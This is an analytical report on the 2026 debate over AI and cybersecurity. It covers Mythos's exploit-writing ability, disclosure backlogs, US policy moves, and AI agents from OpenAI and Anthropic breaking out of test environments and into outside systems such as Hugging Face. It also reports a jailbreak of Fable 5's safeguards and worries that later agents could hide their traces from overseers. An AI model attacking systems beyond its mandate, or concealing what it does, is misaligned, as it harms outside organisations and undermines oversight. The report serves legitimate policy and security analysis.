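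Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, also found that Anthropic's figures didn't match. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger showed 202. Schneier had complained in the spring that something about the data seemed "fishy" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The exact totals are therefore uncertain, though in every version far more flaws are waiting than fixed. In 18 cases developers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it, so other people are finding some of the same flaws while the reports wait, and some of those people may be attackers.

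Companies that search their own code fix flaws faster than open-source maintainers do. In May Anthropic offered business customers a scanning tool based on Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, and within three weeks they had used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to the fact that these companies were repairing their own software and did not have to wait for volunteers. Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that defenders gain by searching their own systems holds up well for such companies. It holds up less well for open-source software, where the person who has to fix the flaw may have no budget and may not want more reports.

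### Whether Mythos resembles a fuzzer

Kapoor and Narayanan think the world has already been through a similar change. In their essay on government intervention for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that fuzzers and symbolic execution tools have been "superhuman" at detecting vulnerabilities for years, because they work at a scale no person can match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders funded much of their development and could use them more effectively because they had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models should call for extraordinary measures if society has absorbed that earlier change.

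They don't claim the earlier change was painless, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids with weak defences to be at real risk this time. They also accept that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They call Glasswing important but insufficient, and want AI-assisted searches for flaws to reach organisations that can't run their own.

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic draw the same comparison. They recall that large-scale fuzzing did help attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but that fuzzers became a standard defensive tool anyway. They expect the same of language models, but only after a transition that "may be tumultuous", in which attackers could have the advantage if AI companies are careless about releases. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how bad the transition will be and how strong a response it justifies.

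Fuzzers can try far more inputs than a person could, but they can't reason about what a program is meant to do. Years of fuzzing missed a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg for this reason. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered pieces called slices, and in one table it uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice here". If an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one gets that number. The program then treats empty space as part of the picture and writes outside its reserved memory. Real videos have a handful of slices per frame, and each extra slice mostly runs code that the fuzzer has already tested, so the fuzzer is unlikely to keep adding them. Someone who reads the code and notices the clash can build the frame on purpose, as Mythos Preview did, though the flaw would be hard to exploit.

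Mozilla says that the best human researchers find bugs that fuzzers miss largely by reasoning through source code, and that computers couldn't do this at all until a few months earlier. Kapoor and Narayanan rank human researchers and automated tools on a single scale of detection ability, with the tools far ahead. This ranking is right for the number of inputs tried but wrong for reading code, where AI has only recently caught up with people.

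Exploit-writing is a bigger problem for the comparison. A fuzzer finds crashes, and a specialist may then need days or weeks to turn one into an attack. The automated systems in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge could attack one another, but only on programs written for the contest. Mythos Preview produced exploits without human help, given only a flaw's public identifier and a pointer to the code change that fixed it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Anthropic was most worried by this ability to build exploits and combine them into complete attacks.

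Only a month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Mythos Preview greatly weakened this evidence that AI favoured defenders.

Exploits are useful to defenders because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, which helps explain the low number of false alarms. But defenders still need to write a patch, test it and get it to users, while an attacker with a working exploit may be ready to attack.

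Mythos Preview can also combine several flaws in one attack. One of its browser exploits used four and escaped two layers of sandbox. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, both Glasswing partners, noticed that it could build a serious attack from minor flaws. Organisations usually fix serious flaws first and leave the minor ones, sometimes for a long time, so their backlogs may be more dangerous than their severity ratings indicate. The partners at least learned which of their minor flaws to fix, whereas an organisation without such a model would have to guess.

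A fuzzer also takes some expertise to use, starting with writing a harness. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and by the next morning they had a complete, working exploit. This supports Murphy and Stone's argument that many firms have been safe mainly because skilled attackers were scarce, although the engineers had unusually good access to the model, so it doesn't show what an ordinary criminal could do. Maintainers can benefit from the same ease of use, but their main constraint is a lack of time.

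The disclosure figures give a rough indication of whether defenders have absorbed anything like this before. Between 2023 and 2025, OSS-Fuzz helped developers find and fix about 140 vulnerabilities a month. From May to November 2026, Anthropic reported about 650 a month, and maintainers patched about 100 a month. The two programmes don't count flaws in the same way, and maintainers have other reports to deal with. Still, maintainers seem to be fixing Anthropic's findings at a similar pace to those from fuzzers, while the reports arrive more than four times as fast.

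The history of fuzzing is probably a fair guide to the long run for software whose makers can patch it quickly. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, expect the defence to win "eventually, probably", especially in phones, browsers and major internet services. They are less hopeful about cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems, and think there may be a few years of constant hacks before then. Kapoor and Narayanan could accept all of this, but "absorbed" would then cover a period in which many people get hurt.

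### A zero-day in criminal hands

On 11 May, five weeks after the Mythos announcement, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web. Several prominent criminal groups were planning to use it against many targets at once. Google told the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

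The flaw was a logic error. The developer had written in an exception based on misplaced trust, so the program didn't always enforce the two-factor check. Such an error doesn't crash the program, so a fuzzer would probably never detect it. Google says that language models are good at spotting contradictions between what a developer intended and what the code allows, although they still struggle with the complicated permission systems of large companies.

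Google has "high confidence" that AI helped both find the flaw and exploit it. Its evidence is mostly the style of the script, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. That is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model for help with the code. Google also observed APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them.

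The criminals still needed a valid password for each account, so protection against phishing would have stopped some of the attacks. But once a password was stolen, the standard advice to turn on two-factor authentication would not have protected an organisation. Google did not name the model the criminals used, but said it didn't think it was its own Gemini. Only selected organisations had Mythos Preview at the time, so the criminals probably used a weaker model.

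## May to August 2026: building resilience or restricting models

By May 2026, the American journalist Derek Thompson had accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument but rejected their advice on security, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He calls their original essay one of the best and wisest pieces he has seen about AI, and he thinks much of the evidence fits it. Three and a half years after ChatGPT came out, US economic growth was average and unemployment was under 5%. Employment and wages were rising for radiologists, who had once seemed likely to lose work to AI.

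Thompson accepts that ordinary technologies can be dangerous. Coal mining and meatpacking were chaotic until regulation caught up, and contests such as the one between lockmakers and lockpickers reached a new equilibrium without destroying the world. But he asks what would happen if AI began to improve itself, which cars and electricity never did. He cites an estimate by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that there is a 60% chance of this by 2028.

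His case for treating AI's risks as abnormal also applies to existing models. New models gain abilities that their developers did not foresee, and he expects AI to become dangerous quickly in many fields, such as cybersecurity and biology. In April, the notes to his podcast episode *The Most Powerful and Dangerous AI Model Yet* (2026) had described Mythos as too dangerous for Anthropic to release to the public. Kapoor and Narayanan quote his conclusion that such risk "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

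An unforeseen ability is a good reason to test a model before release. Deciding whether to withhold the model is harder, because that also depends on how soon someone else will build an equally capable one and what defenders could do with the first model in the meantime. Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, published later in May, is mostly about those two points.

### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

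Thompson doesn't say exactly which restrictions he wants, so Kapoor and Narayanan supply a definition. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat extraordinary intervention as a matter of degree and give three marks of it:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before the harm has happened.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
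- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

They accept that such measures are sometimes justified. But a measure needs stronger justification for each mark it has, and also when a less restrictive alternative exists.

Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild, and say that if governments do it well, it could tilt the offense-defense balance toward defenders by giving them more time. They also call export controls on chips modest. They object to licensing systems in which officials decide which models a company may release or whether anyone may publish open weights. They suspect that milder restrictions would lead to such systems, because each restriction would soon stop working and officials would ask for more. So they want anyone who proposes extraordinary measures to say in advance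 where they would stop, such as whether they would require approval for every release or limit the movement of AI researchers between countries.

Kapoor and Narayanan use nuclear weapons as an example of a technology that governments have restricted with some success. This took inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was possible because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent to uranium for AI. Advanced chips are a partial exception, but running a downloaded model takes far fewer of them than training one. They put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. If a restriction can delay access by only a few months, they argue, the urgent job is to strengthen defences in that time.

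### The encryption precedent

The essay's closest precedent is the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which scrambles data so only someone with the right key can read it. Officials feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages from the police. The government put export controls on the software, proposed requiring a "backdoor" that would always let it read private communications, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. Protesters printed the code of one encryption method on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

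Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced in 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime by sharing instructions.

The encryption case is good evidence that code is hard to contain and that restrictions can deprive honest users of protection. It is weaker evidence of how much harm a freely available model would do. Encryption mainly protects whoever uses it, and it made its users safer at once. A model that writes exploits lets its user break into somebody else's computer, and the people at risk become safer only after somebody fixes their software. The history is also mixed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that terrorism after the invention of dynamite led to broader surveillance powers for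 the FBI, which society accepted.

### Fast attackers and slow defenders

The reply also clarifies that the normal-technology view makes separate arguments about economic effects and misuse. The economic argument depends on slow diffusion, while the misuse argument depends on the offense-defense balance and on people's ability to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan separate the two because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

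This answers critics who thought the argument about misuse depended on everyone adopting AI slowly. The AI Futures Project had objected that the most aggressive users would set the pace, and the espionage campaign of September 2025 showed attackers doing so. Kapoor and Narayanan can now accept both points. For misuse, at least, they can also accept the complaint in *AI Is Not Normal Technology* that slow adoption is a fact about institutions, not the technology.

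The clarification doesn't answer Murphy and Stone's objection about trailing-edge organisations. Slow adoption may protect a hospital's staff from sudden automation, but it also leaves the hospital's old server open to attack.

Separating the two arguments also makes the speed of progress harder to dismiss. If attackers can use a new capability immediately, the speed of progress determines how long defenders have to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan don't draw this conclusion, but their advice to invest now makes more sense if the conclusion is true.

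Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted red-teaming for schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government bodies that can't defend themselves. They also want bug bounties to cover more than technology companies' products. Governments would pay for some of this work, set up early-warning systems and pass on information quickly. They say this approach would be far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation, but they don't estimate its cost.

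Red-teaming and bounties mostly find flaws, and by May finding them was no longer the slow part. A school that learns of 40 flaws from a free test still needs somebody to fix them. The proposals would do more good if the money also paid for repairs and the staff to make them.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the US federal government can build resilience well. Doing so takes legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they say that decades of accumulated veto points and procedures have weakened the government's ability to provide them. The president's administration can restrict an AI company on its own, and a restriction puts the burden on the company that created the risk, which many people find morally satisfying. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that policymakers would either invest heavily in resilience or be forced into extraordinary measures that are more onerous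 and less effective, and in June the administration tried some of both.

### The executive order of 2 June

In late May the White House abruptly postponed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that it had seemed ready to sign, having invited leading AI executives (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). President Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June. The final order requests 30 days of early access to new models, down from 90 in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, 2026, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*).

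The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Their developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and to work with the government to select those partners. The order says this part does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

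The 30 days are for government testing. Trusted partners, such as a hospital supplier or a browser maker, could then search their own code for vulnerabilities before the public release, but the order doesn't set how long they should have. A developer could therefore comply fully and still give defenders very little time.

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, by the think tank CSIS, supports the 30-day review but would make it compulsory for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. CSIS's reasoning is a more precise version of Thompson's worry. The overall ability of new models rises fairly predictably, but some skills improve much more than others, and nobody knows how to predict which ones. Developers and officials therefore have to test each new model to find out.

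Other parts of the order resemble Kapoor and Narayanan's proposals. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. It told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators, so that they don't all search the same software and the most urgent patches go out first. But the order provided no new money. It asked the White House budget office to find out whether existing grant programmes had money available for developers of AI that finds flaws, and it made everything subject to funds Congress had approved or might approve later.

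By the three marks, this was a mild intervention. It was precautionary and came by executive order, but it didn't force any company to hold back a model.

### The order to suspend Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, the company's early-access programme for defenders. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both from all foreign nationals, including its own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

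Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

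On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with an extra filter, which blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so it hinders defenders too. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively.

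The order had all three marks of an extraordinary intervention. Anthropic knew of no harm from the bypass, the burden fell on the company and its customers, and the government acted by letter, without new legislation or a public process. The order also relied on export controls, as the old restrictions on encryption had. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the action unprecedented. The Commerce Department treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although companies had relied for years on three of its own published opinions to the contrary. Congress was considering a bill to give the department that power, which suggests that it may not have had it already. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

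If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension denied attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere, while defenders who had been using Mythos 5 lost access to it for two weeks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that test result, and the government may have known things it didn't disclose. Defenders could still use Anthropic's older models throughout. The episode is strong evidence against sudden restrictions that cut off defenders and attackers together, but little evidence for or against a planned delay in which only defenders have the model.

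This episode partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about escalation. The administration disclaimed any mandatory licensing in its executive order, then demanded a licence under a different law ten days later. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had also called for a system like the one for new medicines, in which developers would have to prove a model safe before release (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, *The Next Mythos Moments*, 2026). But the administration withdrew its restrictions within three weeks, so escalation was not inevitable.

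Anthropic accepts some government power to block a release, but wants the process to be set out in law, transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a process would remove the third mark of an extraordinary intervention but leave the other two.

### Help for states and towns

The June order promised local organisations help that the federal government had spent more than a year withdrawing. Since 2004 the government had funded the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warned state and local governments, schools and public utilities about threats and helped them respond to attacks. State officials testified that they rely heavily on it, according to AFCEA, an association for defence communications.

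The centre's agreement with the government was worth $48.5 million a year. During 2025 the administration withdrew about $11 million of that and barred states and towns from spending federal cybersecurity grants on the centre. It then let the agreement expire. Eight months later the centre had lost dozens of states and more than 10,000 local jurisdictions that could no longer afford its services, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding*. The agreement's annual value was less than half of what Anthropic had committed in free use of its models for Glasswing. The grant programme's future was also in doubt, and Darby (2026), Tennessee's chief information officer, testified about it at a House hearing on 21 May.

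In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn add that the government had cut resources at CISA, its civilian cybersecurity agency, and moved some of the agency's powers elsewhere. They say AI companies have filled the gap with programmes such as Glasswing and OpenAI's Patch the Planet, which can find flaws and write patches. But somebody also has to make sure a patch works on a fragile system that can't stop running, and to help victims recover from an attack, which has traditionally been the government's job. AI companies also have less reason than a government to protect people who are not their customers.

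This is poor support for the premise that institutions will adapt. The cuts to MS-ISAC came before Mythos and before any restriction on it, so the government would probably have neglected local defences even without the attraction of restricting models, which Kapoor and Narayanan blame for how little attention resilience gets. Private institutions did better. Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws in Firefox within weeks, and Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google started work on a common scale for judging how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is. The organisations that adapted had money and engineers of their own. CSIS expects small businesses, open-source projects and utilities to fall behind without outside help, and asks Congress to fund that help.

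### What a few months can buy

The National Academies published their consultation on 24 June. In it, Nadya Bliss, Paul England and Giovanni Vigna expect AI to favour attackers in the near term and possibly defenders later. They think an attacker can use AI to find a flaw, write an exploit and deceive an employee in fewer steps and less time. A defender has to check alerts, coordinate several teams and change a system without breaking it, and these jobs are harder to speed up.

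The National Academies come close to Kapoor and Narayanan's position on policy. The Academies write that limits on models or chips may buy time but are unlikely to last as the technology spreads, so long-term security will depend more on resilience. They make no formal recommendations. In the study's announcement, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), England says the main task is to shorten the time between attackers gaining an advantage and defenders gaining one.

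The original essay opposed restricting tools that find flaws unless the offense-defense balance changed, and three experts now expected the overall balance to favour attackers for a time. Their forecast doesn't strictly meet that condition, because it covers whole attacks, including exploits and deception, rather than flaw-finding alone. But policymakers have to decide about whole models, so the broader forecast is more useful to them. It gives supporters of temporary restrictions a respectable argument, even if the long-run case for resilience is correct.

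Leicht and Phillips-Robins, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, make the best case for delay. Companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used early access to find and patch flaws before attackers could exploit them, and "a few weeks' lead time might have been all that defenders needed". IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* generalizes this into a strategy called *differential access*. Developers would promote wide use of lower-risk tools but release riskier ones in stages, starting with the defenders who matter most. On this argument, it doesn't matter that restrictions soon fail, as long as defenders have patched the flaws by then.

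To see who would benefit, suppose a new model finds a flaw on day 0, the software's maker takes 14 days to write a patch, and attackers can exploit the flaw as soon as they have an equally capable model. The table shows how many days each user is exposed if attackers get such a model immediately and if they get it 90 days later.

| User | Days to install the patch | Exposure with no delay | Exposure with a 90-day delay |
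|---|---|---|---|
| Browser user | 7 | 21 | 0 |
| Hospital | 120 | 134 | 44 |
| Hospital with faster patching | 14 | 28 | 0 |

The delay protects the browser user completely and spares the slow hospital 90 days of exposure. If the hospital also starts patching within two weeks, it has no exposure. On these assumptions, the few months of delay that Kapoor and Narayanan describe are very valuable, and restricting the model works best alongside the resilience measures they prefer.

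The result depends on attackers being unable to exploit the flaw without the new model. Once the maker releases the patch on day 14, however, attackers may be able to use it to build an exploit with an older model. The slow hospital would then be exposed for 120 days despite the delay, only 14 fewer than with no delay. Older models have already exploited some published flaws within hours. Aspen Digital describes work by Niels Provos, who reproduced some of Mythos's findings by running commercially available models inside better supporting software. Where attackers can use existing models this way, faster patching protects the hospital much more than restricting the newest model does.

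Defenders must also be able to use the extra time. By 22 May open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, while Mozilla had fixed more than three times as many in a single version of Firefox. Restrictions can also delay defenders' access to models. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, the White House reportedly held up Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to more firms, partly because it feared a shortage of computing power.

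They support reviews before release but fear hasty decisions. If officials act only on the dangers they happen to hear about, developers have a reason to keep quiet about dangerous abilities they discover, and defenders lose the warning that the delay was meant to give them. They would start with voluntary reviews by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has more AI expertise than most agencies. They would also have the center prepare tests for open-weight models in advance. They regard cybersecurity as the easy case, since a company can patch its code in weeks, while vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer to prepare.

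## July to September 2026: agent break-ins and the authors' revised position

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into outside organisations' computer systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and a fourth in September, according to *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026).

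Until then, the debate about AI and cybersecurity had mostly concerned people who misuse AI. Hackers chose the targets in the 2025 espionage campaign, and criminal groups planned the attack that Google reported in May 2026. In this case, OpenAI had told its model to act like a hacker within the test, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, but nobody had told it to target Hugging Face. The harm came from the companies' own testing, before any customer was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in April 2025 that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and their phishing example assumed that a person had planned the attack.

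Kapoor and Narayanan responded on 14 September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), an essay of more than 13,000 words. They write that most people who work on AI safety saw the break-ins as a crisis for *alignment*, the effort to give AI the aims its developers intend, while most security practitioners saw them as the result of companies skipping basic precautions. They think both groups are partly right, look for a position between the two, and admit several mistakes of their own.

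### Harm before deployment

One of these mistakes was to pay too little attention to the risks of developing and evaluating a model. In April 2025 they had expected governments and firms to have many chances to intervene between a laboratory advance and its effects. But an agent with internet access can harm an outsider on the day someone first tests it. A supporter could save the premise by counting a test as deployment, since somebody did put the agents to work. But deployment could then follow invention within hours, so the premise would give defenders no reason to expect time to prepare.

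The admission also complicates their favourable view of voluntary testing before release, which the June executive order relied on. Testers have to let a model attack to find out how well it does so, which means the tests carry some of the risk they are meant to measure. A government that asks for more tests therefore needs to care about how developers run them.

The break-ins support the case for nonproliferation less than its supporters might hope. Limits on who can obtain a model, or on when a company may release it, would not have prevented the break-ins, because the developers already had the models. Closer oversight of what developers do with their own models might have prevented them.

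### Precautions that companies did not take

Kapoor and Narayanan also say they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions to control their agents. Much of the original essay depends on that assumption. According to the summary in *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, the essay's second part places control mainly with people and organisations, and expects controlling AI to make up a growing share of their work.

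OpenAI was much better placed to do that work than a hospital or a small firm. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), its teams had seen signs of agents breaking out of their test environments as early as May, before the July attack on Hugging Face. Murphy and Stone blamed slow defence largely on a shortage of money and staff, but a rich company can also neglect its defences when it is in a hurry.

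In their September essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that lawmakers should make this clear. They also call for investment in research on controlling more capable agents, in turning known techniques into usable tools, and in the organisational changes needed for companies to adopt them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to "pace the frontier". Kapoor and Narayanan think standards for how AI companies govern themselves should be a key way to do this.

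These proposals are fairly consistent with their earlier opposition to extraordinary interventions. Liability has none of the three marks of such interventions that they listed in May, since it applies after the harm, falls on the company responsible and works through the courts. Governance standards are precautionary, but legislators can adopt them through the normal process. The original essay's claim that people can keep control of AI without a technical breakthrough is harder to defend. Kapoor and Narayanan now say that controlling AI agents is an unsolved problem, and that people will be able to control future agents only if they invest enough. Steady research may be enough, but the claim now depends on unfinished work.

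In liability cases, showing what caused a harm should be easier than usual when the developer has records of what its agents did, but intent may be harder to prove. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, told Straight Arrow that hacking law applies to people who *knowingly* break into a system, and OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face. A new law could settle this by making developers responsible for break-ins they carelessly allow.

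### Jaggedness

Kapoor and Narayanan say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity because they underplayed *jaggedness*, AI's tendency to be far ahead in some tasks and behind in others.

Averages can hide this kind of progress. If an index gives ten skills equal weight, and in one year nine of them improve by 10% while the tenth triples, the index rises by 29%. Someone who watches only the index, or how much people use AI at work, would see moderate progress and miss the skill that tripled.

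Hacking was a likely candidate for sudden improvement because, as Withers had pointed out, developers can train models on practice attacks. An agent can also attack a server without the owner's cooperation, whereas one that manages a hospital's records needs permission and the staff's trust. Kapoor and Narayanan now write that cyberoffence has unique properties that let agents carry it out autonomously.

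In April 2025, "AI as Normal Technology" predicted that AI would far surpass people in relatively few real-world intellectual tasks. That may still be right, but if one of those tasks is breaking into computers, the prediction is less reassuring, and it is harder to argue that the speed of progress in AI methods doesn't directly influence AI's effects. Slow diffusion may delay AI's effect on hospital administration for years, but attackers could use AI against a hospital before the hospital adopts it.

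Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts took the Hugging Face attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" threshold for cyber ability. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that security practitioners mostly saw no new milestone. Tests of Mythos in April had already pointed to much of this ability, but the break-ins added evidence from real systems, where Withers had found that models did worse than in tests.

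Jaggedness explains the past convincingly but gives little help in predicting which skill will improve next. This is a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's advice to identify specific risks and defend against each one. They name cyberoffence, biological risks and military AI, the last of which they had left out of their original analysis. In 2025 Narayanan was less worried about cybersecurity than about pandemics, but the trouble came first in cybersecurity. A list of risks drawn up today could have a similar gap. Testing each new model broadly, as CSIS recommended, would help to fill it.

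### A plausible shift toward attackers

The most important change for policy is in Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the offense-defense balance. In April 2025 they wrote that automated flaw-finding tends to favour defenders. They now think it plausible that more capable agents will upset the balance. They say they can't be certain, but they warn that agents "might soon make widespread cyberoffense possible" and consider the evidence strong enough to justify urgent action.

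Kapoor and Narayanan had opposed restricting tools that find flaws unless the balance between attackers and defenders changed. By their own account it has not clearly changed, so that condition is still unmet. But they now consider a plausible shift enough reason to act urgently. This is closer to the AI Futures Project's advice to act on a best guess, as with Covid-19, although the action they want is to help defenders and improve control of agents.

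The attack on Hugging Face is mixed evidence about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Lennart Maschmeyer, a cybersecurity scholar at Georgia Tech writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, thinks it supports his view that defenders will gain more in the long run. He argues that attackers need creativity and deception, which AI is weak at, while defenders need fast and accurate detection, which it is good at. OpenAI's agents took 17,600 actions within four days, which made them conspicuous, and Hugging Face used its own AI agents to spot them. Maschmeyer says Hugging Face spotted them "almost instantly", but that is hard to reconcile with four days of activity, and the agents had already got in. An intruder with more reason to hide from its victim might also have been less conspicuous.

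He recommends exploiting AI intruders' weaknesses with systems that mislead them and waste their computing budget. Defenders have long used decoy systems against human hackers, so this would adapt an existing defence, as the original essay expected.

The attack also produced some of the best evidence yet for two of the original premises. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with Anthropic's models, their safeguards blocked its requests, and it had to use Chinese open-weight models instead. The models could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, and the restrictions deprived a defender of a useful tool. According to Hutchins, OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the models it was testing, so the attacking agents could do things that the best models on the market refused to help their victim investigate. Narayanan and Kapoor had assumed that defenders would have at least as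 much access to capable AI as attackers, but in this case the defender had less.

### Security or alignment

Kapoor and Narayanan side with the security practitioners and call the break-ins "primarily a security story". They object to treating a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself, which assumes that an endless list of dangers will follow. They would spend any extra money on *AI control*, meaning ways to limit and monitor what agents do, before alignment.

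Anthropic moved in the other direction. Hall reports that in July the company said its first three incidents were more failures of operations than of alignment. In September, after finding a fourth, it put more weight on alignment. It said that mistakes in setting up the tests had made the break-ins possible, but that the models' biased reasoning and recklessness had also played a part.

Both accounts can be true, because the harm could have been prevented either by a properly isolated test or by a model that stopped when it had reason to think a system was real. The practical question is which a company can achieve sooner. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security firm Trail of Bits, told Hall that alignment looks much harder to work on than his own work does. He suggested that better security may therefore be a more achievable place to start.

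Control extends the monitoring and narrow permissions that Narayanan and Kapoor relied on from the beginning. If control can't work without alignment, the original essay's case for safety fails, because people will have to find out how to give AI the right aims before they can use powerful agents safely.

### Whether the warning came in time

Kapoor and Narayanan think the break-ins support the continuity hypothesis, that small harms will come before severe ones. The behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. The public reacted fiercely to fairly small harms, and Kapoor and Narayanan credit the AI safety community with keeping up the pressure on companies.

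Ajeya Cotra, who had debated Narayanan in 2025, helped investigate the attack for the evaluation group METR. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she agrees that the attack was a major warning but thinks it might be the last clear one, because later agents could cover their tracks better and AI companies could play down what they find.

Her argument exposes a gap in the hypothesis, because small harms are useful as warnings only if somebody notices them. If agents get better at concealment as they become more capable, the small harms may still come first, but nobody will learn from them. The agents' clumsiness in July is weak evidence of how the next generation will behave.

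People also have to act on what they notice. OpenAI noticed something in May, but its agents still attacked Hugging Face in July. The hypothesis predicted the order of events well, but that did not prevent the attack. The fierce public reaction may help protect other companies if it leads AI developers to change how they work.

### The case for established security

In the Lawfare article *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) argues that the companies had used faulty test environments and that the models had not outsmarted them. He says security standards that are years old would have prevented the failures. He doesn't know whether the dramatic claims about Mythos are true, but thinks companies should do the same things either way.

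Other practitioners agree. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026), a statement from the digital-rights group EFF, cites reports on the Hugging Face attack as evidence that stronger isolation and monitoring could have prevented or limited it. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), former CISA official Matt Hartman lists similar measures, including limits on what agents are allowed to do. He accepts that these measures will somewhat reduce speed and capability. Kapoor and Narayanan also say that known control methods would have prevented the attack.

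Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry attack in 2017, extends the argument to attacks by criminals. *Machine Speed is a lie* (Hutchins, 2026) disputes security vendors' claim that AI has made attacks so fast that only AI can stop them. Attacks have been automated for decades. The Morris worm of 1988 infected 10% of the internet in under 24 hours. Emotet, a criminal network that spread through convincing emails, had infected 1.6 million systems by the time authorities shut it down in January 2021. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins says most criminals haven't adopted them, because it is easier to buy a ready-made hacking service.

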